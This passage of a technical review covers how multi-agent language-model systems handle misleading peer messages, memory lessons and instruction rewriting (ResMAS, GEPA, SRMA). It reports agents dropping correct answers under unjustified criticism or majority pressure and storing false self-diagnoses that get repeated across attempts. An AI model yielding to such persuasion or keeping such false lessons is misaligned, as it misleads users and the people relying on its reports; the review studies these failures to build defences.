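A rule based on confidence caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, scored 0.81 to 0.83, no higher than the models' measured self-knowledge. Combining three measures of confidence did not beat the best single one. Hu also measured how much a model's answers varied over repeated attempts, which scored 0.71 at best and barely improved when the number of attempts rose from 6 to 24.

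A classifier trained on word frequencies in one model's written reasons for 452 revisions scored 0.46, about chance. A capable model reading the same reasons might find a signal that the classifier missed, so Hu goes too far in concluding that they contain no usable signal.

Hu also steered the models by adding a fixed pattern to each model's internal activity, the one that distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones. At moderate strengths, steering changed harmful and beneficial revision by almost the same amount. At the strongest setting, harmful revision in Qwen2.5 3B fell by 63 points and beneficial revision by 30, but Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable effect. Hu rejects steering at this strength as a filter because it loses so many beneficial revisions. Still, an agent whose peers are often wrong would benefit overall, so steering was weakly selective in Qwen2.5 3B.

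Larger models were not clearly better. Qwen2.5 was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters and scored between 0.67 and 0.83 at sizes from 7 billion to 72 billion. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.64 to 0.73. On mathematics problems without answer options, two other models scored 0.58 to 0.85.

These are all open models, most of them small, and none is close to the leading systems of 2026. Most of the questions were multiple choice. Hu notes that the scores are lower bounds, since a better method might extract more from the same signals.

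The use of bare votes matters even more. Hu's identity holds for any message, but when the message is only a count, a filter has little information beyond what the model already knew. If a peer points out that the agent forgot to convert miles to kilometres, the filter can check that claim. Hu accepts that evidence, tools and solving the problem from scratch can all raise the limit, because they add information.

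### When a group starts out wrong

Hu also let groups of 6 to 24 agents revise their answers over three rounds. On questions that invite common misconceptions, groups ended on the correct answer 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, when most agents began with it, and 0% to 32% of the time when most began wrong. The contrast was similar on school science questions, though fewer groups settled on a wrong answer.

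Neither adding agents nor hiding their confidence changed this. Groups of different models scored below their best member. Correct minorities lost 71% to 100% of the time, although each run had only 5 to 21 such cases.

A simple model explains roughly where groups tip. If agents move towards the most popular answer, the correct side wins only when it outweighs the largest group behind a single wrong answer. On average, 61% of the wrong agents shared the same wrong answer, and wrong agents were 0.95 times as confident as correct ones. With *p* for the share of agents that start out correct, the two sides balance when:

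*p* = 0.61 × 0.95 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.37

Hu took these numbers from the agents' first answers, not the outcomes of the group discussions. The groups tipped at about this point.

Hu then added a hypothetical filter to the simulation and looked at groups with at least four wrong agents for every correct one. Without a filter, all of these groups settled on the wrong answer. A filter with an AUROC of 0.64 reduced this to 98%, and one with 0.89 reduced it to 41%. Reducing it to 5% took an AUROC of about 0.96. No model in the study came close to that, and the 0.89 came from one model on one set of questions. The 0.96 threshold is an estimate from a simplified model that Hu calls illustrative, so it should not be used as a target for real systems.

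An ordinary majority vote also fails when most voters share a mistake. The lock-in therefore shows only that exchanging votes did not correct the mistake, not that discussion made these groups worse. In the debates on misinformation, where agents could give reasons, some groups recovered from a shared false passage.

### Two environments that produce the same text

Hu's argument concerns the information a model has about its own answer. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for text-only judges of any capability.

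Suppose one company's delivery figures count boxes of twelve, another's count single items, and nothing the agents write reveals which unit is in use. A reflecting model sometimes proposes the lesson "multiply the figures by twelve" and sometimes "use the figures as they are". Each lesson is right for one company and wrong for the other. A text-only judge receives the same text in both cases, so it cannot accept a lesson only where it is true.

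The theorem gives each environment an error *v* between 0 and 1. At every step, the model proposes one lesson with probability μ, the opposite lesson with probability μ, and otherwise something that has no effect. An accepted lesson changes the error as follows:

helpful lesson: *v* becomes (1 − κ)*v*

harmful lesson: *v* becomes κ + (1 − κ)*v*

The number κ sets how strongly a lesson acts. Whichever lesson helps in one environment harms in the other.

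If the error starts at 0.3 in both environments, with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, accepting a lesson lowers it to 0.15 in one and raises it to 0.65 in the other, so the sum of the two errors rises from 0.6 to 0.8. In general, accepting a lesson changes the sum *S* to *S* + κ(1 − *S*), which is larger than *S* whenever *S* is below 1. The sum therefore never falls below 0.6. A judge that rejects everything keeps the error at 0.3 in both environments, and no text-only judge can get it below 0.3 in both. The same limit holds on average for judges that decide partly by chance.

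A test that can measure the error accepts only the helpful lessons. At each step it has a 25% chance of halving the error, which multiplies the expected error by 0.875. The expected error after ten steps is:

0.3 × 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.079

Accepting everything lets in as many harmful lessons as helpful ones and draws the error towards 0.5. After ten steps it is:

0.5 − 0.2 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.489

So in this case, a system that stores every reflection does worse than one that never reflects.

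This theorem covers only the worst case. If most companies count single items, a judge with that background knowledge could assume it and do well on average, failing only for the unusual company. Real models have a lot of such knowledge, which is why text-only judges are often useful. The theorem also does not apply to text whose correctness can be verified from the text alone. It further assumes that the successful test measures the error exactly, which real scores seldom do.

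### False diagnoses in memory

The theorem assumes that some reflections are harmful, and logs from real agents contain clear examples. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming task in which a Reflexion agent had to write a function, named "double_the_difference", that adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the reflecting model inferred, apparently from the name, that the function should double the difference between the list's elements. The agent then rewrote the program to do that.

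A system that stores such a diagnosis can repeat the mistake many times. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied old logs of Reflexion agents that ran on GPT-3.5 in a text simulation of household chores. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections stored for these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although every new attempt began with the correct instructions.

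The study offers weaker evidence that these false memories caused the failures. Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It solved none of the other 14 within ten attempts.

But the original logs list a solution for all 16 tasks, 12 of them within ten attempts, so the agent without a memory did worse overall. The paper also reports a score of 0 out of 16 within ten attempts for the original agent, which does not match the logs. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible. The two quick solutions suggest that false memories can do harm, but two tasks are too few to show how often.

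More accurate diagnoses also did little to help the agent solve tasks. GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two of the 16 tasks. Dixit and colleagues also wrote a program that listed the agent's failed or repeated actions, and gave this list to the reflecting model. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved three tasks. A record of what happened in the environment can make a diagnosis more accurate, but the agent must also be able to act on it.

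### Recording a judgement before reading criticism

Reflection may work better if the agent does part of it before a misleading message arrives. In Bui's main method, an agent privately records its claims, the evidence for each and its confidence. When criticism comes, the agent follows a rule for using this record. It keeps well-supported claims when an objection is vague, checks them when an objection is specific, and fixes or asks about claims it was unsure of.

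Bui tested the method on five Gemini models, each of which reviewed 15 correct reports or calculations and 5 flawed ones. A simulated user criticised all 20, but the criticism was justified only for the flawed ones.

| Method | Correct drafts that the agent broke | Flawed drafts that the agent fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 |
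| Record written before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 |

Most of the difference came from when the agent wrote its record. According to Bui, an agent that has already read the complaint writes a weaker record that agrees with the critic. The rule mattered too. In a separate test on program patches, neither the record nor the rule worked without the other. The reviewers in the earlier drafting experiments had no rule for when to stand by their first answer, which may be why answering before they saw the draft did not protect them.

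The method was also more selective than a simple instruction to stand firm. Bui gave four of the models hints on 476 hard academic questions. Half the hints were valid and half were mistaken. The score was the average of the share of mistaken hints a model resisted and the share of valid hints it accepted. The method raised this score by 5.7 to 7.4 points. Increasingly strong instructions to stand firm mostly made models reject valid hints as well as mistaken ones.

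These gains are compatible with Hu's limit. Writing a record can stop an agent from discarding knowledge it already had, though it gives the agent no new knowledge about whether it was right. Some of Bui's agents also had a performance signal from tests they ran before writing their records.

It is unclear how well the method would work on peer messages. The mistaken criticism was usually a brief complaint with no failing example, so an agent could dismiss it as vague. A misleading peer often supplies detailed reasoning. Under the rule, the agent would then have to check that reasoning, which helps only if it is able to do so. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, also had little room to improve. It broke none of its 15 correct drafts when it had no record, and one when it had a record.

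### More critics, or no peers at all

Ozer and colleagues tried to improve reflection by replacing Reflexion's single reflecting model with several critics in different roles, such as a sceptic and a logician, and a judge that combined their diagnoses into one lesson. With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 44% to 47% on 100 encyclopedia questions and from 76.4% to 82.6% on programming problems, but the method needed about three times as many model calls. An extra attempt may explain part of the programming gain, because the new method was allowed three attempts and their replication of Reflexion only two.

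An evaluator with known answers or program tests, not these critics, decided whether an answer was wrong. The critics ran only after it reported a failure, so they saw a correct answer only when the evaluator made a mistake, as when it rejected "Stone Brewing Co." because the stored answer was "Stone Brewing". The results are evidence that several critics can write better lessons than one, but not that critics can recognise a misleading message.

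*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared revision with and without peer messages. Ten copies of a small model answered difficult mathematics and science questions, revised their answers over two further rounds, and voted. Before revising, each copy read the reasoning of the other nine in the debate version, but saw only its own previous answer in the isolated version. Isolated revision was at least as accurate as debate in every configuration, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

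The debating agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. In the worst case, the group voted for a wrong answer on about 32% of the questions even though at least one agent had the correct one.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared debate with majority voting on a set of school mathematics problems. Three agents that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses per question, got 83.0% right. A majority vote over nine independent answers got 88.2%. A 2026 conference paper, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, describes growing evidence that debate may do no better than single-agent methods, and sometimes does much worse.

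Bertalanič and Fortuna's result supports isolation more than reflection, because the isolated agents had no misleading messages to detect. The study's only baseline without revision was a single agent, so the comparison also cannot separate the benefit of reviewing an answer from the benefit of voting. All ten agents were copies of one model answering the same question, so they had little to tell each other. When each agent holds different evidence, as in the stock example, isolating them would also remove information that the task requires.

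## Writing better instructions from records of being misled

Developers can see which messages corrected an agent and which misled it on questions with known answers. They can give these cases to a reflecting model and ask it to rewrite the agent's instructions. Zhou and colleagues built ResMAS around this idea. First, a small language model trained for the purpose designs a network that determines which agents read which others. ResMAS then rewrites each agent's instructions to suit its place in the network.

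### Collecting cases of help and harm

The team answers a batch of training questions over three rounds, and ResMAS checks every agent's answer in every round. It saves a revision as a positive example if the agent's answer went from wrong to right between consecutive rounds, and as a negative example if it went from right to wrong.

For each agent, the reflecting model receives the agent's current instructions, the instructions of the neighbours it reads, and both sets of examples. The prompt warns that all the agents are unstable and that a neighbour's answer may belong to a different question. The model must reason first, then write new instructions of at most five sentences that do not mention any particular question.

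In the negative case from the stock example, the agent gave up its correct count after reading the incomplete summary. Suppose that on another question the inventory sheets were a day old, and the summary correctly led the agent to add a delivery of 60 crates. A model that sees only the first case may tell the agent to ignore summaries. If it sees both, it can look for how they differ and write a narrower rule that tells the agent to compare sites and dates first.

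The instructions that ResMAS produces can be much vaguer. One published example for mathematics tells the agent to sift through the other agents' responses, "identifying valid insights while remaining wary of misleading information", but gives no guidance on how to recognise either.

ResMAS also leaves out some useful examples because it saves an exchange only if the agent's answer changed between right and wrong. It saves nothing when an agent keeps a wrong answer although a neighbour has the right one, or when an agent correctly ignores a bad message. Some saved changes may also have little to do with the neighbours, because a model can change its answer by chance. The paper describes no step that filters these out.

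### Why both kinds of case matter

The clearest evidence for using both kinds of case comes from training, which changes a model's parameters rather than its instructions. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They trained one version only on cases where the model should resist persuasion, another only on cases where it should accept it, and a third on an equal mix.

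The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Training | Kept a correct answer when challenged | Adopted a correct answer when offered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% |

Training on resistance alone made the model stubborn. Training on both improved resistance even more and left acceptance about where it started.

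Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the model trained on both decided whether to switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative alone predicted about 96% of its decisions. How confident the messages sounded made no significant difference. The balanced examples therefore seem to have taught the model to use its self-knowledge, which also limits the filters Hu studied.

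*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) found the same tradeoff when Llama 3.1 8B was exposed to three rounds of persuasion. On safety questions, a version trained only to resist gave up 0.7% of its correct answers but accepted only 1.2% of valid corrections. A version trained both to resist and to accept corrections gave up 14.0% and accepted 70.3%. But on knowledge questions, this balanced version gave up 73.5% of its correct answers, so a balanced set of examples does not guarantee good judgement.

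The evidence on rewriting instructions is mixed. In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested a single agent on encyclopedia questions. They grouped its answers by similar features and selected a group with many errors. In one version, they gave a reflecting model only the errors from that group, and in another they also included correct answers from it.

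On 500 held-out questions, the instructions written from errors alone fixed 35 answers and broke 19, while those written from errors and closely matched successes fixed 54 and broke 9. Instructions written from a random mix of errors and successes did nearly as well, fixing 52 and breaking 14, so including successes mattered more than choosing closely matched ones.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, did not find such a clear advantage. They compared nine ways of generating and selecting new instructions on five sets of questions, using Qwen3.5 9B both to answer and to reflect. Showing only failures raised accuracy by 8.0 points on average, against 7.5 for a balanced mix of failures and successes. Most of the 8.0-point average came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose by 33.7 points. Showing only failures lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on graduate-level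 science questions.

Showing successes also didn't consistently protect correct answers. On that mathematics set, the failures-only instructions made 7.5% of the previously correct answers wrong, while the balanced ones made 25.0% wrong. On a test of following detailed instructions, the figures were 19.2% for the failures-only instructions and 11.5% for the balanced ones. Zhou and Cheng ran each search once per set of questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

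Neither experiment tests the kind of examples that ResMAS uses. Both count any question the agent got right as a success, while a positive example in ResMAS is a mistake that the agent corrected after reading its neighbours' messages. The case for showing examples of both help and harm from peers is therefore strong for training and plausible for instructions, but none of these studies tests it directly on instructions for handling peer messages.

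### The resilience measure

Zhou and colleagues define resilience as the share of a team's normal accuracy that remains, averaged over all possible error rates. With *F*(*p*) for the team's accuracy when each agent has probability *p* of giving a random response in each round, the resilience *R* is:

*R* = (1 / *F*(0)) × ∫₀¹ *F*(*p*) d*p*

A score of 1 means that errors do not lower accuracy at all. In practice, the researchers measure accuracy at six error rates and join the points with straight lines:

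*R* ≈ [*F*(0) + 2*F*(0.2) + 2*F*(0.4) + 2*F*(0.6) + 2*F*(0.8) + *F*(1)] / [10 × *F*(0)]

Suppose a team's accuracy is 0.80 without errors and falls to 0.78, 0.72, 0.60, 0.40 and finally 0.10 as the error rate rises in steps of 0.2. Its resilience is:

*R* ≈ (0.80 + 1.56 + 1.44 + 1.20 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 8 = 5.90 / 8 ≈ 0.74

Dividing by the error-free accuracy can make a weak team look better than it is. Suppose a second team scores 0.50, 0.50, 0.48, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.10 at the same error rates. Its resilience is 4.00 / 5 = 0.80, higher than the first team's, although it is never more accurate and is usually much less accurate. One real chess team, which Zhou and colleagues use as an example for their network designer, has a resilience of 0.812 but an accuracy of only 0.406.

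The measure also weights error rates above and below 50% equally. A developer whose agents fail 5% of the time would learn more from the accuracy at low error rates than from the combined score.

### How well ResMAS worked

The experiments used teams of 10, 15 or 20 copies of Qwen2.5 32B with 10 to 60 links. The reflecting model, GPT-4o mini, worked from 32 training questions per task in batches of four, so one pass gave eight updates. The tasks were solving difficult mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and naming a valid move in a chess game.

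Zhou and colleagues compared ResMAS with several other methods. OPRO shows a model earlier instructions with their scores and asks for better ones. TextGrad passes written criticism back to the instructions. GPTSwarm adjusts both the instructions and the links between agents. Averaged over the nine combinations of team size and number of links, their resilience scores were:

| Task | OPRO | TextGrad | GPTSwarm | ResMAS |
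|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.835 |
| Multiple choice | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.759 | 0.809 |
| Chess | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.751 | 0.805 |

ResMAS scored highest in all 27 individual comparisons, leading the next best method by 0.002 to 0.091. Chance could easily explain the smallest leads, but it is unlikely to explain a lead in every comparison.

It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the examples of help and harm. OPRO and TextGrad are designed for single agents, so the researchers gave every agent the same instructions and put the team in a random network. GPTSwarm designs a network, but the researchers kept only its most probable links to stay within the limit. In the one network they show, this left some agents disconnected from the rest.

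The ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, tested each of the two stages only as a whole. Resilience fell on all three tasks when a random network replaced the designed one, and also when the agents kept their original instructions. No version removed only the positive or only the negative examples. The closest was a version tuned for accuracy, which dropped the negative examples and had higher accuracy and slightly lower resilience. But its network was also designed for accuracy, so dropping the negative examples may not explain the difference.

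In the most expensive case, 20 agents with 60 links on mathematics, rewriting the instructions took 22 minutes and 4.1 million tokens and cost $0.90. Developers have to repeat this for every task and every combination of team size and number of links. Training the network designer took about 12 hours on eight processors, but only had to be done once.

ResMAS rewrites instructions with little computation, partly because it has no acceptance test for individual changes. The paper describes no step that compares new instructions with the old ones on held-out questions before replacing them. Such a test would be slow if it used the full resilience measure, since measuring a single team of ten agents on mathematics can take a few hours.

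Without a test, a bad rewrite can remain in use until a later batch happens to correct it. After Koh and colleagues made their first successful change, the reflecting model proposed another. They tested it and discarded it because it fixed 7 of 500 validation answers but broke 36.

### Random answers and persuasive ones

ResMAS teaches agents to cope with random responses, which are easier to handle than most misleading messages. An answer to a different question often looks out of place, and scattered errors do little harm in a majority vote. But a wrong draft or a false passage addresses the right question and may give reasons. Becker and colleagues found that relevant false passages did much more damage than irrelevant text.

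Tan and colleagues tested an instruction much like the ones ResMAS writes, but against repeated persuasion. They told Llama 3.1 8B to be "cautious and critical", to accept correct information and to avoid being swayed by incorrect information. This barely helped on knowledge questions, where the model gave up 94.8% of its correct answers, down from 96.7%. On safety questions, it gave up 81.1%, down from 94.2%, and accepted 87.3% of valid corrections, up from 71.7%. A general warning can therefore help somewhat, but this one left the model easy to mislead.

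Newer models may follow such warnings better, but vague instructions may not help them either. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied automatic changes to agents that used GPT-5.4 for banking and programming tasks. Of 16 specific changes, 15 led to a higher success rate than generic reminders, such as to check tools and verify results. The reminders changed the success rate by between −4.2 and +0.4 points compared with the original agents. They were not about peer messages, but the results are a reason to prefer a rule about sites and dates to a general warning to be careful.

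### How GEPA searches for better instructions

GEPA, the program by Agrawal and colleagues that produced the instructions about missing information, tests its proposals as it goes. It treats a complete set of instructions for all the agents as one candidate, and works as follows:

1. GEPA divides the available tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. It scores the original instructions on every validation task.
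2. It picks a candidate and one agent whose instructions it will change. The agents take turns.
3. It runs the candidate on three feedback tasks and records the chosen agent's inputs, reasoning and outputs, along with the score and any written feedback.
4. A reflecting model reads this record and writes new instructions for that agent.
5. GEPA runs the changed candidate on the same three tasks, and discards it unless the average score improves.
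6. If the score does improve, the candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
7. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 6 until it has used its allotted number of runs. It then returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA finds the best score on each validation task and keeps every candidate that reaches it on at least one. It removes any candidate that another one matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. It then chooses at random among the rest, favouring those that are best on more tasks. Always picking the candidate with the best average, a more usual choice, can leave the search stuck because each new attempt then varies the same approach.

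Suppose there are four validation tasks. The agent receives a misleading message in the first three and a helpful one in the fourth. With candidate A, the agent is wary of its peers and solves only the first three tasks. With candidate B, it trusts them and solves only the fourth. With candidate C, it solves only the first two. GEPA drops C because the agent solves those two tasks and one more with A. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B has the lowest average score of the three, but it stays in the pool because it lets the agent use the helpful message, which A does not. A later revision of B may lead the agent to reject misleading messages while still using helpful ones.

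In experiments with Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the best candidate.

GEPA can also merge two candidates that share an ancestor but have had different agents' instructions changed. If one has better instructions for the agent that writes summaries and the other for the agent that reads them, the merged candidate takes both. Merging raised the average gain with GPT-4.1 mini from 12.2 to 13.3 points, but lowered it with Qwen3 8B from 9.6 to 7.2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to when and how often they merged. Another possible cause is that instructions that work well separately don't always work well together.

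### What the reflecting model gets to see

ResMAS and GEPA give their reflecting models different evidence:

| | ResMAS | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions shown | The agent's own and those of the neighbours it reads | The agent's own |
| Cases shown | Answers that changed for better or worse after the agent read its neighbours | The agent's work on three randomly chosen tasks |
| Explanation of the result | Whether each answer was right | A score and, where available, written feedback |
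| What the model may write | At most five sentences, with no mention of a specific question | General strategies and detailed facts about the task |

ResMAS makes the effect of a message easier to see because it has the agent's answers from before and after the message. GEPA may show only that an agent read a summary and then failed, so the reflecting model has to infer whether the summary caused the failure.

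When information is missing, GEPA's written feedback is more useful than a record of answers turning right or wrong. Such a record would show that something had failed, but not which document the agent needed. On the encyclopedia questions, GEPA's feedback lists the relevant documents that the system has not yet found, which probably helped the reflecting model discover that agents should search for what a summary leaves out.

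GEPA also lets its reflecting model include specific facts, which may help or may tie the instructions too closely to the examples. On encyclopedia questions, Zhou and Cheng got 43.6% accuracy when they asked for such facts and 37.3% when they prohibited them, but the effect varied a lot between sets of questions. As a compromise, the prompt in *AgentGrad* (2026) shows the reflecting model wrong outputs next to correct ones but tells it to avoid rules that solve only those examples.

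Other methods compare two attempts at the same task, which removes differences between questions. *ContraPrompt* (2026) pairs a failed attempt with a later successful one and looks for a reasoning step that only the successful attempt contains. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) adds an earlier success on the same task to GEPA's record of a failure when a suitable one exists. A similar pair could show the same agent answering the same question with and without a peer's message, as Gong and colleagues did to measure harm.

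The reflecting model also needs a way to identify which instructions to change. A rule for handling conflicting evidence may apply to the whole team, while a rule for reading inventory sheets concerns one agent. *CEPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the instructions into a shared part and a part for each agent. It revises the shared part first, with guidance to focus on communication and disagreements, and then the individual parts. It chooses among the versions by validation score.

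On questions about long documents, an existing method for rewriting instructions raised a team's accuracy from 54.1% to 57.9%. Splitting the instructions into parts raised it to 58.6%, and adding separate guidance for each part raised it to 61.0%. Most of the gain over the existing method therefore came from the guidance, which told the reflecting model what kind of problem to look for in each part.

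## Keeping a change only when the score improves

GEPA discards new instructions that fail to raise the score on a few test tasks. Chen and colleagues apply a similar rule to the lessons that agents write into a shared memory. In their method, Stochastic Reflective Memory Ascent (SRMA), a language model can propose any lesson, but the lesson stays only if a worker scores strictly better with it than without it.

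### One round of the method

SRMA relies on a verifier, a program that examines a worker's output and returns a diagnosis and a number from 0 to 1, called the risk. A risk of 0 means that the verifier found nothing wrong.

Suppose a worker has to convert 20 delivery records into numbers of items. Eight of the records count boxes of twelve and the other twelve count single items, but the records do not state which. A stocktake gives the true totals. One round then goes as follows:

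1. The worker converts the records using the current memory, which is empty, and treats every figure as single items.
2. The verifier compares the results with the stocktake. Eight of the 20 are wrong, so the risk is 0.40.
3. A language model reads the worker's output, the diagnosis, the subtask and the current memory. It writes a lesson: multiply delivery figures by twelve.
4. The system adds this lesson to a copy of the memory, which becomes the candidate.
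5. The worker converts the same records again with the candidate memory and otherwise identical settings.
6. The verifier scores the new results. The lesson fixed the eight wrong conversions but broke the twelve right ones, so the risk is 0.60.
7. Because 0.60 is not below 0.40, the system throws the candidate away and keeps the old memory.

In the next round, the model might propose multiplying only the figures from the northern supplier. If that fixes seven of the eight errors and breaks nothing, the risk falls to 0.05 and the lesson stays. With *m* for the current memory, *m*′ for the candidate and *R* for the risk, the rule is:

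keep *m*′ only if *R*(*m*′) < *R*(*m*)

A tie counts as a failure, so lessons that make no difference do not pile up. Every proposal requires an extra run of the worker. SRMA also scores the current memory again in each round, in case the environment has changed.

### A lesson is a message to every worker

A lesson in shared memory acts as a message to every worker that reads it, but it usually arrives without the reasoning a worker would need to question it. A false lesson can also keep an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that an online service always fails with a certain setting, and then avoids that setting. In an agent that runs for weeks, one such lesson might affect thousands of decisions. One remedy in the survey is to make the agent cite specific past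 events for each lesson. This discourages baseless claims, but it would not have stopped the first lesson in the delivery example, which could cite eight real failures.

SRMA would have stopped it, but the algorithm measures risk for only one worker on its own subtask, while all the workers share the memory. A lesson about the northern supplier may help the worker under test and confuse another worker whose records come from elsewhere. SRMA also tests each lesson on the subtask that prompted it, not on held-out tasks. That makes sense if the aim is to finish that subtask, but it gives less assurance about the lesson's effect on later tasks.

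Chen and colleagues analyse how far one worker's gain can conflict with the team's. They assume that the team's result is the sum of the workers' results plus effects between pairs of workers, each at most κ in size. If a worker has such effects with at most *d* others and changes its output while they keep theirs, the change in the team's result differs from the change in its own by at most 2*d*κ. With *d* = 2 and κ = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.08. A worker that improves by 0.10 is therefore sure to help the team, but one that improves by 0.05 could make the team's result up to 0.03 worse. An orchestrator can reduce this conflict by splitting the task into parts that overlap less. The bound does not remove the gap in the check, though, because it assumes that only one worker's output changes, and a shared lesson can change several at once.

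### Why keeping every lesson can stop helping

Some lessons remove errors and others add them. Let *e* be the expected error, meaning how far a worker's expected result falls short of the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that each new lesson removes at least a share γ of the current error on average and adds at most ν:

*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γ)*e*ₜ + ν

Take γ = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, and suppose that the process does no better than this bound. An error of 0.65 falls to 0.57 after one lesson and to about 0.51 after two. Progress then slows, because the correction is a share of an error that keeps shrinking, while each lesson still adds 0.05. The two effects cancel when:

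0.2 × *e* = 0.05, which gives *e* = 0.25

After *T* lessons, the general bound is:

*e*_T ≤ (1 − γ)^T × *e*₀ + (ν/γ) × [1 − (1 − γ)^T]

The starting error matters less with each lesson, and the bound approaches ν/γ. In the example, the error is about 0.29 after ten lessons and never falls below 0.25. A memory that starts with an error of 0.10 would get worse, reaching 0.13 after one lesson.

The same formula fits the earlier example of the two companies with different units. If the system accepts everything in that example, γ is 0.25 and ν is 0.125, which gives the limit of 0.5.

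ν/γ is only an upper limit on the long-run error. Chen and colleagues construct a process whose error ends at exactly ν/γ, so no lower limit holds for every process that meets the assumption. But a particular process may do better. For example, if a model writes harmful lessons only while the worker is still making mistakes, the error could fall to zero even without a check.

A positive floor becomes unavoidable only under an extra condition, which Chen and colleagues call persistent harmful commitment. From every memory that the process can reach, the expected error after the next lesson must satisfy:

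*e*ₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ′)*e*ₜ + ν′, with ν′ greater than 0

Here γ′ is the largest share of the error that a lesson can be expected to remove, and ν′ is the least error it adds. Even a perfect memory would then be expected to get worse. In the long run, the error cannot stay below ν′/γ′. If γ′ is 0.25 and ν′ is 0.04, this lower bound is 0.16. Together with the earlier numbers, this puts the long-run error between 0.16 and 0.25.

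Developers can test the condition on logs by checking how the error after each lesson depends on the error before it. In the old Reflexion logs, agents stored near copies of the same false diagnosis. This suggests that something like the condition can occur, though Dixit and colleagues did not measure the error before and after each lesson.

### Why the checked process can approach zero

With the check in place, the measured risk never rises, because the system discards every lesson that fails to lower it. The process could still get stuck, so Chen and colleagues add two assumptions about the lessons that the model proposes.

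One is that the model keeps finding improvements. Whenever the risk *R* is above zero, the chance that a proposal passes the test must be at least *c*₁*R*^β, where *c*₁ is a positive constant and β lies between 0 and 1. The other is that the improvements are not too small: a lesson that passes must remove at least a share *c*₂ of the risk on average. If *c* is the product of *c*₁ and *c*₂, the expected risk after a round is at most:

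*R* − *cR*^(1+β)

The speed depends on β. If β is 0, the chance of finding an improvement does not have to fall as the memory gets better, and the expected risk shrinks geometrically:

*r*_T ≤ (1 − *c*)^T × *r*₀

If β is above 0, improvements may become rarer as fewer mistakes remain. The expected risk still goes to zero, but only at a polynomial rate:

*r*_T ≤ (*r*₀^(−β) + *c*β*T*)^(−1/β)

Suppose half of all proposals pass and each passing proposal removes 40% of the risk, so *c* is 0.2. Starting from a risk of 0.5, the geometric bound is about 0.05 after ten rounds and close to zero after fifty. With the same *c* but β = 1, the bound is 0.25 after ten rounds and 0.08 after fifty. Chen and colleagues construct cases that match the geometric bound exactly, and others that match the polynomial bound up to a constant factor in the number of rounds.

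The assumption that the model keeps finding improvements is strong. Suppose a worker needs two lessons, one about units and one about dates, and neither helps without the other. SRMA would try them one at a time and reject both. It would then be stuck at a positive risk unless the model happened to propose both in one lesson. GEPA has some protection against such dead ends because it keeps a pool of different candidates, while SRMA keeps a single memory.

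A system can reach zero measured risk and still make errors. The guarantee applies to the real task only if the true error is never more than a fixed multiple of the measured risk. An exact simulator or a complete proof checker can meet this requirement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with an incomplete set of program tests, the result applies only to the test score. The theory also requires that the same memory get the same score each time, so a system whose outputs vary has to score each memory repeatedly.

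To see whether real agents follow the predicted curve, the researchers recorded 412 decisions to keep or reject a lesson. They used three runs to estimate the constants and held out two others. They estimated β at 0.52, so improvements did become rarer as the risk fell. With a starting risk of 0.65, the fitted formula gives a risk of about 0.08 after ten rounds.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the held-out runs and a typical error of 0.032. Almost any two falling curves correlate strongly, so the small error is better evidence than the correlation, though the error comes from only two runs.

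### A budget game with hidden limits

Chen and colleagues first tested their theory in two games, using MiniMax-M2.7 for all agents and five runs per condition. In Resource Contest, each worker has a hidden cap between 0 and 10. The workers probe their caps, and an orchestrator divides a budget among them. The best possible reward in a round equals the highest cap, so the task is to find the worker with that cap and rely on it. The performance signal is the game's report that an allocation has exceeded a cap.

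The table shows the total reward in three versions of the game. ε-greedy is a standard rule that usually picks the best option found so far and occasionally tries another at random.

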